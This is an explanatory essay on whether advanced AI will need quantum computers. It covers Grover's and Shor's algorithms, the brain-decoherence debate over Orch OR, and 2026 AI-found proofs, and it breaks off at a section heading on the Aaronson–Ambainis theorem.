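# Quantum computing, hardware choice and AI timelines

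## What does it mean to say that future AI will run on quantum computers?

Quantum computers store and process information in the quantum states of physical objects, such as single ions or small superconducting circuits. Today's AI systems, including those that write code, hold conversations and prove theorems, run on classical computers, which work on ordinary bits and include the graphics processors (GPUs) in AI data centres. Some physicists and company executives expect this to change. A few of them think that advanced AI is impossible without quantum hardware. Others expect quantum machines to speed AI up or supply it with data, and a number of researchers expect little effect. Evidence for one of these positions may have no bearing on the others, so it helps to assess them separately.

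### How present systems learn

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. Training starts from random weights. To train a language model, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a formula called the loss measures how far off the prediction was. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. This procedure is called gradient descent, and backpropagation is the efficient way to compute the gradient, working backwards from the output layer. Most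 of the arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and GPUs can do many of these multiplications at once.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Google DeepMind's Atari-playing systems of the 2010s learned this way from only the screen pixels and the game score. Language models now go through a similar stage on problems whose answers a program can check.

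A self-learning system improves with little human instruction, whether from data, from its own trials or from research on itself, in which AI agents design and run the experiments that shape the next model. This definition doesn't specify the substrate, or physical hardware, so someone who thinks that self-learning needs qubits has to argue for that from cost or from physics.

The argument from cost is that if AI's progress comes from hardware, and present hardware is becoming expensive, it is natural to look for a new kind. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, an essay for the journal *Dædalus*, Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven (2026) attribute the success of neural networks mainly to faster hardware and larger datasets, since the learning algorithms have changed remarkably little. Developers tend to enlarge the training data in proportion to the network, so the work in one pass over the data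 grows roughly as the square of the network's size. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that training a large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours of energy.

### Qubits, with a two-qubit example

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the unit of quantum information, can be in a weighted combination of the two, called a superposition, until someone measures it. The weights, or amplitudes, resemble probabilities but can be negative or complex numbers. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability of the corresponding result.

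Two qubits have four possible readings (00, 01, 10 and 11), so it takes four amplitudes to describe them. Suppose that one reading, 11, solves a small puzzle, and that a circuit can recognise the solution when given it. The search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 changes the amplitudes like this:

| Stage | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even superposition | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
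| After the recognising circuit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| After the mixing step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the start, a measurement would give each of the four readings with probability 1/4. The recognising circuit then reverses the sign of the solution's amplitude, which makes the average amplitude (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2)/4, or 1/4. The mixing step replaces each amplitude with twice this average minus the amplitude itself. The amplitude of each wrong reading becomes 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and that of 11 becomes 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. A measurement now gives 11 with certainty after one use of the recognising circuit, whereas a classical program that checks candidates one by one may need three checks.

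In the mixing step, amplitudes cancel or reinforce each other, which is called interference. This has no counterpart in ordinary probability, because probabilities are never negative and so cannot cancel. The two qubits are also entangled in the middle row, which means that they cannot be described separately. If they could, each amplitude would be the product of one number from each qubit, and the amplitude of 00 times that of 11 would equal the amplitude of 01 times that of 10. Both products are 1/4 in the top row, but they are −1/4 and 1/4 in the middle row.

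Many popular accounts wrongly say that a quantum computer tries every answer at once and reads off the best. For example, *Why quantum computing is the catalyst for AI*, by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, says the machine "evaluates every path at once and identifies the exit directly". In the middle row of the table, the circuit has acted on all four candidates together, but a measurement at that point would return one of them at random, which is no better than guessing, and would destroy the superposition. The answer becomes readable only after interference has removed the wrong ones, and for most problems nobody knows a step that does this quickly. Grover's method works for any list, but the number of rounds grows with the square root of the list's length. A million candidates take about 800 rounds, compared with half a million classical checks on average. The computer scientist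 Scott Aaronson corrects the same error at the top of every page of his blog, including *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026).

Spiropulu and Neven write that one operation can update all 2ⁿ amplitudes of an *n*-qubit state, but only a comparatively small number of bits can pass in or out. This bottleneck matters a good deal for AI, which learns from enormous quantities of ordinary data.

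### Physical qubits, logical qubits and advantage

The example assumed perfect qubits. A physical qubit is a single noisy device, and small disturbances from its surroundings corrupt its state. Padmapriya Mohan explains in *Policy considerations at the intersection of Quantum Technology and Artificial Intelligence* that engineers therefore encode one logical qubit across several physical ones, so that they can detect and correct errors. A machine that corrects errors faster than they build up can run long computations reliably and is called fault-tolerant. The number of physical qubits alone is therefore a poor guide to what a machine can do. By late 1996, researchers had established that a noisy quantum computer can efficiently simulate an ideal one if the noise is weak enough, according to *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) on Quantum Frontiers, the blog of a Caltech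 quantum institute.

Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer does a stated task better than any known classical method, in time, memory or the amount of data needed. IBM and the startup Algorithmiq used a looser commercial definition when they announced an advantage in the summer of 2026. According to PYMNTS's *IBM CEO Foresees Quantum Computing Growth by 2029* (2026), they meant trusted solutions that are more efficient, cheaper or more accurate than those of leading classical methods. Under both definitions, an advantage applies to a particular task and is measured against the classical methods known at the time. An advantage in simulating a material does not imply one in training a language model, and it can disappear when someone finds a better classical algorithm.

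### Four versions of the claim

"Future AI will run on quantum computers" can mean at least four things:

- Quantum computing is necessary: classical machines cannot reach advanced AI, or cannot reach some stated level of it, such as general human ability.
- Quantum computing is an accelerator: classical machines could get there, but quantum ones will make training or running AI much faster or cheaper.
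- Quantum computing is a source of data or a component: AI stays mostly classical, and quantum machines supply training data or take over a few specialised calculations.
- Quantum computing is close to irrelevant: it has little bearing on how capable AI becomes, or when.

Peter Chapman, then chief executive of IonQ, which builds and sells trapped-ion quantum computers, told GeekWire in 2019, "I think you need a quantum computer to solve strong AI." The next year, in VentureBeat's *IonQ CEO Peter Chapman on how quantum computing will change the future*, he wrote that the brain is an electrochemical computer and that classical machines lack the power to simulate the chemistry inside a neuron, even after a million more years of Moore's law. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that nature isn't classical and concluded that strong AI probably isn't either.

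Feynman was talking about machines for solving quantum problems. To apply his point to AI, Chapman must also assume that an intelligent machine has to reproduce the brain's chemistry, and he does not argue for this. He also cited the "very limited success" of early artificial neural networks as evidence for his view, but such networks are now the basis of every leading AI system. He was more hesitant about machine learning, admitting that he had not spent enough time on it to understand it. He still suggested that training might be faster because a quantum computer can work "in parallel", which is close to the error described above.

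Spiropulu and Neven make a more careful case that AI with access to quantum resources will have capabilities that AI on purely classical hardware cannot reach. Spiropulu is a particle physicist at Caltech and a co-founder of the quantum networking startup Bohr Quantum Technology; Neven founded and leads Google's Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab. Their example is factoring a 2,048-bit number, which would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. Some fifty years of attempts have failed to produce an efficient classical method, and they doubt that AI alone will find one. They also argue that because matter carries all information, the laws of physics determine which operations are possible. They expect the most advanced AI to eventually use the richest set of operations that physics allows. They predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by its hundredth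 birthday, which is 2056 if counted from the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. They also entertain a quantum theory of consciousness, but their computational thesis does not depend on it.

A language model trained entirely on GPUs that sends a factoring job to a quantum computer over the internet has "access" to quantum computation, so it meets their definition of Quantum AI. It would be classical except for one ability that no purely classical system has. The factoring example therefore directly supports the component version, but it is little evidence about whether learning or reasoning needs qubits. Similarly, the argument from physics gives a reason to think that the best possible AI would use quantum operations where they help, but it doesn't establish a limit on what classical AI can do without them. The word "inaccessible" can only mean impractical here, because a classical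 computer can carry out any quantum computation given enough time and memory, though some tasks would require prohibitive amounts.

Spiropulu and Neven also give the accelerator version in the same essay, where they hope that quantum states will one day hold large training sets compactly and cut the cost of training. Mohan, writing as a policy fellow at the Canadian AI institute Mila, says it is widely acknowledged that sufficiently advanced quantum devices could significantly accelerate AI, because so much of AI is linear algebra and some quantum algorithms for linear algebra are exponentially faster. She also reports the counter-argument that quantum computers will suit heavy calculations on small datasets better than the large datasets of modern AI. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* has the boldest wording, looking forward to "quantum-enhanced AI overpowering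 classical AI". The post presents its author's own research and concedes there is a long way to go.

In the data version, quantum computers generate training data for classical AI, as Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) describes. The standard example is chemistry, where classical AI models already learn to predict the properties of molecules from calculated examples. A model can be only as accurate as its examples, and accurate ones are hard to calculate classically for molecules whose electrons interact strongly. Spiropulu and Neven compare a quantum computer in this role to a programmable laboratory for experiments nobody could otherwise perform. This is the most modest of the three positive versions because it requires no change in how AI learns and relies on quantum simulation, where even sceptics about AI applications expect quantum computers to do well.

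Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who has also worked at OpenAI, is one of those sceptics, though he is confident that quantum computing works. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* (December 2025), he ranked its main known applications: simulating quantum physics and chemistry, breaking much of today's cryptography and, eventually, "some modest benefits" for optimization, machine learning and other areas, which will probably take a while to win out in practice. In *Before we start on quantum* (2026), he tells anyone who asks whether a quantum computer can "turbocharge" language models now that the people selling that idea are frauds. He has said that he holds no quantum investments and sometimes takes consulting fees for assessing quantum startups.

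Chad Orzel, a physicist at Union College in New York State, goes further in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI* (2025). He grants that a quantum computer could run any program, but says the same is true of a bag of pennies with rules for flipping them. Quantum speedups need problems with the right structure, and he sees no clear sign that the linear algebra inside AI has it. Without a speedup, a quantum computer would perform the same steps as a GPU, but far more slowly. Orzel also doubted that the AI of 2025 deserved its name, a judgement that has aged badly, but his point about quantum computing does not depend on it.

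The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Spiropulu and Neven list a quantum counterpart for most classical machine-learning methods, but when they ask whether the theoretical advantages matter in practice, they answer, "We don't know yet." They point out that neural networks came out of trial and error, and that the quantum versions cannot be tested fairly until quantum computers are much larger. Aaronson starts from the algorithms that theorists already understand and expects little until someone finds better ones. They disagree mainly about how much to hope for from methods that nobody can yet test at scale.

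### What evidence would bear on each version

The claim that AI needs quantum computers fails for any task a classical system can do, and it has largely failed for mathematics. In late November 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) described a run of AI proofs that included the Riemann hypothesis, the separation of VP from VNP (an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem) and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. Earlier that month, a startup announced that it had used one of Anthropic's Claude models to prove one of Aaronson's conjectures about the limits of quantum speedups. The models behind these proofs run on conventional chips. Strong AI in Chapman's sense covers every intellectual task a human can learn, so success in mathematics alone does not show that classical hardware is enough for it. Anyone who claims that strong AI needs quantum computers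 would now have to name an ability that classical systems cannot acquire, or show that the brain relies on quantum computation for something that matters to intelligence.

Showing that a quantum computer accelerates AI requires comparing the whole quantum process, including loading the data, correcting errors and reading out the result, with the best classical method on a task that AI developers care about. Gartner (2026), a firm that advises companies on technology purchases, found no such peer-reviewed demonstration on a production AI workload, and said that vendors who offer "quantum AI" usually mean hybrid or quantum-inspired techniques. The source of any gain also matters. In September 2025, the bank HSBC and IBM reported that data processed on a quantum computer improved predictions about bond trades by up to 34 percent. The gain vanished when they replaced the noisy hardware with a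 noiseless simulation of the same circuits. Aaronson took this as a sign that the gain had nothing to do with quantum speedup, and argued that researchers should demonstrate a speedup on some problem, even a useless one, before they look for business benefits.

Researchers can test the data version by checking whether a model trained on quantum-generated examples predicts real molecules or materials better than one trained on the best classical calculations and laboratory measurements. Success would matter for science even if it didn't make AI more capable in general, which would have to be measured separately. For some tasks, training data may not be enough. Quantum Frontiers notes that if a quantum computer can efficiently compute and verify a property of a physical system, and that property is hard to compute classically in typical cases, there may be no classical model of practical size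 that can learn to predict it. The AI system would then have to keep using the quantum computer after training.

Whether quantum computing affects AI timelines depends on dates as well as algorithms. Suppose classical systems reach some level of ability in 2030, and quantum computers large enough to help with training arrive in 2040. The accelerator version could still be true, but quantum computing would not have affected when AI reached that level.

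## Does intelligence require quantum physics?

If advanced AI required quantum computers, no amount of spending on GPUs would produce it, and its arrival would depend on progress in quantum hardware. One argument for this requirement is that qubits can solve problems that bits cannot. Another, held by some physicists, is that the human brain relies on quantum effects that an ordinary computer could not reproduce.

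### What quantum computers can compute

A classical computer can run any quantum program by doing the arithmetic of the two-qubit example on a larger scale. It stores the list of amplitudes, updates the list at each operation, and at the end picks a reading at random with the right probability. But the list doubles in length with every added qubit. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which take up about 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Three hundred qubits have about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some simulation methods need much less memory, but in general they take exponentially longer as the circuit grows.

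Given unlimited time and memory, quantum and classical computers can solve exactly the same problems, and some problems are beyond both. Alan Turing's example from the 1930s is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. If a program H could always do this, someone could write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that the second program will stop, it runs for ever, and if H predicts that it will run for ever, it stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Running H on qubits would not avoid this contradiction, because the second program could simulate those qubits, however slowly.

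Any claim that AI needs quantum computers must therefore be a claim about speed or memory, unless quantum machines can somehow break this rule.

### Hypercomputation and superintelligence

Solving a problem that no classical computer could solve, even with unlimited time, is called hypercomputation. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argue that quantum computers cannot do it and so offer no special route to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Their main argument has three premises:

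1. Theories of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, tie superintelligence to growing computing power.
2. Physics limits the power of classical machines, and quantum computers would need hypercomputation to get past the barrier.
3. Quantum computers cannot hypercompute.

The third premise is well supported. Proposals for hypercomputers always seem to need something infinite, such as infinitely many steps in a finite time or infinitely precise measurements. A qubit's amplitudes vary continuously, so an exact description could take infinitely many digits, but Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can extract more than *n* bits of information from *n* qubits. Grabowska and Gunia also rely on a version of the Church–Turing thesis, according to which an idealised classical computer can compute anything that a physical device can. This thesis could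 turn out to be false if physicists discover new laws, but the case against hypercomputation on standard quantum computers doesn't depend on it, because a classical machine can simulate those computers.

The second premise is much weaker. Humans cannot solve the halting problem in general, so an AI system could far exceed them without solving it. Classical AI has improved for decades without hypercomputation because developers had more computing power and better methods. A quantum computer that trained the same networks a thousand times faster could bring superintelligence much closer, even though it would compute nothing that a classical computer can't.

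Grabowska and Gunia give separate reasons for doubting that quantum speed would help. Theorists conjecture that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Exact reasoning about probabilities in a large network of linked events is at least as hard. But classical computers face the same difficulty, and AI systems get by with approximate answers. In reinforcement learning, several studies found quadratic speedups in how an agent chooses its actions, but the agent must still wait for its environment to respond, which limits the gain. These points justify modest expectations but do not rule out the accelerator version.

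Some abilities may be feasible only at quantum speed. Factoring large numbers may be one, but people cannot do that unaided, so an AI system could match human abilities without it. Human-level AI would need qubits only if classical machines could not, in practice, reproduce some human ability, and people usually look for such an ability in the brain.

### Gödel's theorem and the mind

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose bases his case on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any consistent set of rules for proving facts about arithmetic that a computer could apply. Gödel showed how to construct a statement which amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules are consistent, they cannot prove it, and so it is true. Penrose's argument runs roughly as follows:

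1. Suppose that a mathematician's grasp of arithmetic comes from running some algorithm.
2. The mathematician can see that this algorithm is sound, and therefore that its Gödel statement is true.
3. The algorithm cannot prove that statement.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the algorithm cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The second step is the doubtful one. An algorithm that captured a person's mathematical judgement would be so complicated that nobody could inspect it and be sure it was consistent. Without that assurance, the mathematician knows only that the statement is true *if* the algorithm is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. People also make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem does not limit a system that sometimes contradicts itself.

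Even if Penrose were right, his argument would also apply to quantum computers, because an algorithm can reproduce everything they do. He appeals to an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity, in which superpositions collapse by themselves in a way no algorithm can imitate. If that were how people think, neither a GPU nor the machines IonQ sells would be enough for strong AI.

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed this idea into a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In this theory, the quantum process happens in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that form part of the scaffolding inside cells. The proteins in the tube walls, called tubulins, act as qubits. A superposition of two arrangements of matter collapses after a time *t* = *ħ*/*E*, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational energy of separating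 the two arrangements. Each collapse is supposed to produce a moment of experience.

*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that the original version of the theory set *t* at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, and this required about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins to act together. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose began using much shorter times. At 10⁻⁷ seconds, the quantum state has to last only 1/250,000 as long, but it must include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or 50,000 times as many.

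### How long a quantum state could last in the brain

Heat and collisions make it hard to maintain a superposition in warm, wet tissue. The loss of quantum behaviour through contact with the surroundings is called decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly decoherence would happen in the brain.

When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions pass through a membrane some 8 nanometres thick. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, each of those ions would be in a superposition of inside and outside. Whenever a water molecule or another ion bounces off one of them, its path afterwards depends on where the ion was, and this destroys the superposition. One collision pins an ion down to about 0.03 nanometres, so a single collision with any of the million ions is enough. The lifetime is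 roughly

τ ≈ 1/(*N n σ v*),

where *N* is the number of ions in superposition, *n* is the density of the particles that hit them, *σ* is the effective target area for a collision and *v* is the relative speed. The result is about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a travelling kink in the tube's electric polarisation, with a charge of about a thousand electrons, in a superposition of two positions. He calculated that the electrical influence of just the nearest ion would destroy this state in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. He concluded that cognition is a classical process and that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with modelling the brain as a classical neural network. He added that any better-protected quantum process would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This is a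 good argument against lasting superpositions of thoughts, but it doesn't exclude a hidden quantum calculation, because a quantum computer also ends with a measurement and passes on a classical result.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, replied that Orch OR has no superposed kinks. In their theory, each tubulin is in a superposition of two shapes, and the positions of its atomic nuclei differ between them by only femtometres, about seven orders of magnitude less than the distance Tegmark used. They also replaced the kink's charge with the weaker field of a dipole, since nearby ions screen the charge, and allowed for water's effect on electric forces. Their corrected decoherence time is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or up to a tenth of a second if ordered water and a protein gel shield the microtubules.

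Most of this improvement comes from the smaller separation. But two shapes that differ so slightly affect nearby ions almost identically, and they must affect the neuron differently to influence thought. Hagan and colleagues also object that Tegmark's formula predicts shorter-lived superpositions as the temperature approaches absolute zero, contrary to experience. They acknowledge that their corrected formula does the same, so the objection also casts doubt on the lifetimes they calculate.

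Later estimates still differ. The review *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) cites 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ seconds. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos, 2025) gives about 10⁻⁶ seconds, by modeling the inside of the tube as a cavity that traps electromagnetic waves.

| Process | Time in seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decoherence of a neuron both firing and resting | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ | Tegmark |
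| Decoherence of a microtubule kink | 10⁻¹³ | Tegmark |
| Decoherence in the microtubule cavity model | 10⁻⁶ | Mavromatos and colleagues |
| Decoherence of tubulin shapes, unshielded | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Hagan and colleagues |
| Decoherence of tubulin shapes, shielded | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Hagan and colleagues |
| A neuron firing | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Tegmark |
| Speech, thought and movement | 10⁻² to 1 | Tegmark |

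Both sides agree about the first row, since Hagan and colleagues accept that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely and say that no current quantum theory of the brain uses them. The two sides disagree about whether superpositions of something else inside the neuron matter for thought. A long-lived superposition would not be enough to show that they do, because a quantum computation also needs controlled operations and a way for the result to reach the rest of the brain.

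### Experiments on microtubules and anaesthetics

*Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a review from March 2026, found no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature. The most relevant measurements come from microtubules outside the body, where energy moves about 6.6 nanometres along the tube after light excites tryptophan, a building block of tubulin. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduce this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*. Ma and Wang think this pattern is hard to explain with purely classical hopping. Still, 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one pair of tubulins, and Orch OR requires at least billions of them to share a quantum state.

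Ma and Wang report that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules were harder to anaesthetise with isoflurane, and that another group broadly replicated the effect in mice. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, cites such findings as support for Orch OR, along with reported signs of entanglement in the living human brain. The drug experiments suggest that some anaesthetics act partly on microtubules. But microtubules also support neurons and carry materials along them, so interfering with them could affect the brain without any quantum computation. In October 2026, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* was still arguing for measuring coherence in microtubules directly. It predicts that clinical doses of anaesthetic will reversibly weaken the cooperative light emission that researchers have observed in tryptophan networks.

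One strange result involves xenon, an inert gas that works as an anaesthetic. Its isotopes are almost identical chemically, but the nuclei of some have spin, a quantum property that makes them slightly magnetic. *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems* (Wang and Ozturk, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which mice were given xenon with a low dose of isoflurane. Stopping half the mice from righting themselves took 22 percent xenon if the isotope had spin, but only 15 percent if it did not. The experimenters suggested that xenon with spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own anaesthetic effect.

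Wang and Ozturk offer an explanation that needs no quantum state spread across the brain. Many biological molecules exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, and these can filter electrons by spin. In their model, a similar interaction affects how easily xenon reaches its targets. They suggest testing whether the isotopes dissolve differently in oil, and stress that everything depends on whether other researchers can reproduce the mouse result. A successful replication would show only that spin affects how a drug works. All chemistry depends on quantum physics, but a classical computer can imitate what a chemical system does without copying every electron.

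### Consciousness and problem-solving

Spiropulu and Neven cite early, unpublished data from their own field showing a similar xenon effect. They say that, if confirmed, it would be strong evidence that theories of anaesthesia or consciousness should consider quantum processes. Their essay describes a proposal, co-written by Neven, that a moment of consciousness occurs whenever a quantum system enters a superposition. This is nearly the reverse of Orch OR, where experience comes with the collapse of the superposition. To test the proposal, researchers would link quantum states in a person's brain to a quantum computer and see whether the person's experience expands in a controlled way. Nobody yet knows how to build such a link, and the planned first steps are xenon experiments on fruit flies and brain organoids (small clusters of lab-grown brain tissue).

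Consciousness here means having experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Intelligence, in AI forecasts, means the ability to solve problems. If experience required quantum states, a classical AI system might feel nothing and still design drugs, run a company or improve its own code. Spiropulu and Neven connect quantum processes with consciousness and free will, but they give no example of a problem that people can solve only because they are conscious. Penrose holds that conscious understanding lets mathematicians recognise truths that no algorithm could establish, so his argument bears on what AI can do as well as what it might feel.

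Grabowska and Gunia point out that people are not good at factoring, although one might expect them to be if their brains were quantum computers. This is only weak evidence against quantum computation in the brain, because people are also slow at long division, which classical computers do easily. A brain could use quantum effects for some narrow purpose without being able to use them for arithmetic.

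### What classical AI achieved in 2026

Three of the AI proofs that Aaronson described on his blog in 2026 bear directly on Penrose's claim about mathematics. Models running on conventional chips found all three. One proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Another determined the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the amount of computation grows as the matrices get larger. The third proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage quantum computers can have on problems without special structure.

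These results show that discovering mathematics at this level does not require qubits or some non-computable form of insight. They do not contradict Gödel's theorem. Each proof is a finite series of steps that a computer can check, so a classical program with unlimited time could always have found it by trying every possible series. The AI systems showed that classical machines can find such proofs in a practical amount of time. Penrose could still say that the systems do not understand what they prove, but that would mean understanding in his sense is not necessary for solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

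The proofs are weaker evidence about abilities that are harder to check, such as political judgement or skill with physical objects, though brain research gives no specific reason to think that these need quantum hardware. The proofs also don't show how human mathematicians think, since a machine can reach the same result by a different method. Quantum computers might still be able to do the same work with fewer resources. Some tasks, such as factoring very large numbers, may remain impractical for classical AI, however good it becomes at mathematics.

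## Which problems can quantum computers solve faster, and by how much?

A fault-tolerant quantum computer will probably perform each operation far more slowly than a GPU, so it can be faster only on problems where it needs far fewer steps. To search an unsorted list, it needs about the square root of the number of steps a classical computer needs. To factor a large number, it needs vastly fewer steps than any known classical method. For many other problems, nobody knows of a quantum method that needs fewer steps.

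### Grover's search with a million candidates

The two-qubit example found one answer among four in a single round, and the same two operations work on a list of any length *N*. Theorists measure the work required in queries, where one query is one use of the circuit that recognises the solution. They treat this circuit as a black box, which the algorithm can run but not inspect.

With a million candidates, every amplitude starts at 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. The recognising circuit changes the solution's amplitude to −0.001. The other 999,999 amplitudes don't change, so the average stays very close to 0.001. The mixing step then subtracts the solution's amplitude from twice the average, which gives 0.002 − (−0.001) = 0.003. Each early round adds roughly 0.002, so the next one raises the amplitude to about 0.005.

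| Rounds or checks | Amplitude of the solution | Chance that a measurement gives it | Chance that a classical search has found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0009% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 400 | 0.72 | 52% | 0.04% |
| 785 | 1.00 | almost 100% | 0.08% |
| 1,570 | 0.00 | almost 0% | 0.16% |

The speedup comes from squaring the amplitude. When *k* is much smaller than √*N*, the amplitude after *k* rounds is about 2*k*/√*N*, so the probability of success is about 4*k*²/*N*, whereas *k* classical checks succeed with probability *k*/*N*. The amplitude peaks after about (π/4)√*N* rounds and then shrinks, so the program has to stop near the peak.

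Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1997 that quantum algorithms can achieve at most a quadratic speedup on a black box with no known structure. Blanc, Docter and colleagues recount this result in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026).

Real problems are rarely black boxes, though. In 2023 Miles Stoudenmire and Xavier Waintal argued in a preprint that Grover's algorithm offers no quantum advantage, because a classical computer could find the answer with far fewer queries. Aaronson replied in *Of course Grover's algorithm offers a quantum advantage!* that their method examines the circuit's inner workings, so it doesn't solve the black-box problem. In a comment on the same post, Alex Meiburg explained that the amount of computation their method needs depends on how much entanglement the circuit creates. It grows exponentially for hard problems and stays low only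 in cases that classical algorithms could already handle.

Still, an algorithm that uses a problem's structure can be much faster than one that only tests candidate answers. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a long list of conditions, called clauses, that each involve at most three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, so Grover's search takes about 2^(*n*/2), or 1.414ⁿ, steps. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page that tracks the problem, the best classical algorithm in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, which is fewer than plain Grover search. A quantum computer could do better than both by searching over the random choices that the classical algorithm makes, which would take about 1.143ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, ignoring constant factors, plain Grover search would take about 10¹⁵ steps, the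 classical algorithm about 4 × 10¹¹, and the combined method about 650,000.

### Why factoring gains so much more

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can pick a smaller number, such as 7, and list the remainders when its powers are divided by 15. The remainders 1, 7, 4, 13 repeat, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of that remainder, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. If a starting number fails, the program can try another. Finding the period is hard because, for a number with hundreds of digits, the period can also have hundreds of digits, and a classical computer cannot work through a list that long.

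A quantum computer finds the period in four steps:

1. It puts the exponents from 0 to 15 in an even superposition and computes the remainder for each of them.
2. It measures the remainder. If the result is 4, only the exponents 2, 6, 10 and 14 are left in the superposition. Measuring the exponent now would give one of these at random and reveal nothing about the spacing.
3. It applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, in which every possible reading from 0 to 15 gets a contribution from each of the four exponents. For the reading 4, the contributions all point the same way and reinforce each other. For the reading 2, they alternate in sign and cancel. Only 0, 4, 8 and 12 survive, each with probability 1/4.
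4. It measures again. A reading of 4 gives 4/16 = 1/4, and the denominator is the period. A reading of 12 gives 3/4, with the same denominator. The readings 0 and 8 do not give the right period, but a quick check exposes this and the computer can start again.

Each round of Grover's search moves a little amplitude towards the one entry that differs from the rest of the list. In Shor's algorithm, a pattern repeats at regular intervals across the whole list, so a single Fourier transform can cancel almost all the wrong readings together. The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits in the number being factored, while for the best known classical methods it grows faster than any fixed power. Theorists have proved that a classical computer needs exponentially more queries to find the period of a black-box function, but they have not proved that factoring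 itself is classically hard.

The other large gain is in simulating quantum systems. A quantum computer can hold the state of 300 interacting two-state particles in 300 qubits, without storing the impossibly long list of amplitudes, and simulate how that state changes in small time steps. The number of operations grows only as a power of the number of particles. Finding the system's state of lowest energy, however, can be hard even for a quantum computer.

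Aaronson's *Updates!* describes an experiment that used a 103-qubit superconducting processor to measure how information scrambles in a many-particle system. The experimenters claimed a verifiable speedup over the best classical methods, which Aaronson said would be a great step towards a useful quantum advantage, if true. He contrasted this with experiments that only produce random samples, such as one in China that detected 3,050 photons. A classical computer needs exponential time to check those samples directly.

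Structure in a problem doesn't always lead to a large quantum speedup. In the collision problem, each value in a list appears exactly twice, and the task is to find a matching pair. This takes roughly √*N* queries on a classical computer and the cube root of *N* on a quantum computer. Aaronson explains in *The Collision Lower Bound After 12 Years* that the problem has more structure than the one Grover's algorithm solves and less than the one Shor's algorithm solves, but the speedup is still modest. This is good news for cryptography, because a very fast quantum algorithm for finding collisions would have broken hash functions such as SHA-256.

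### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

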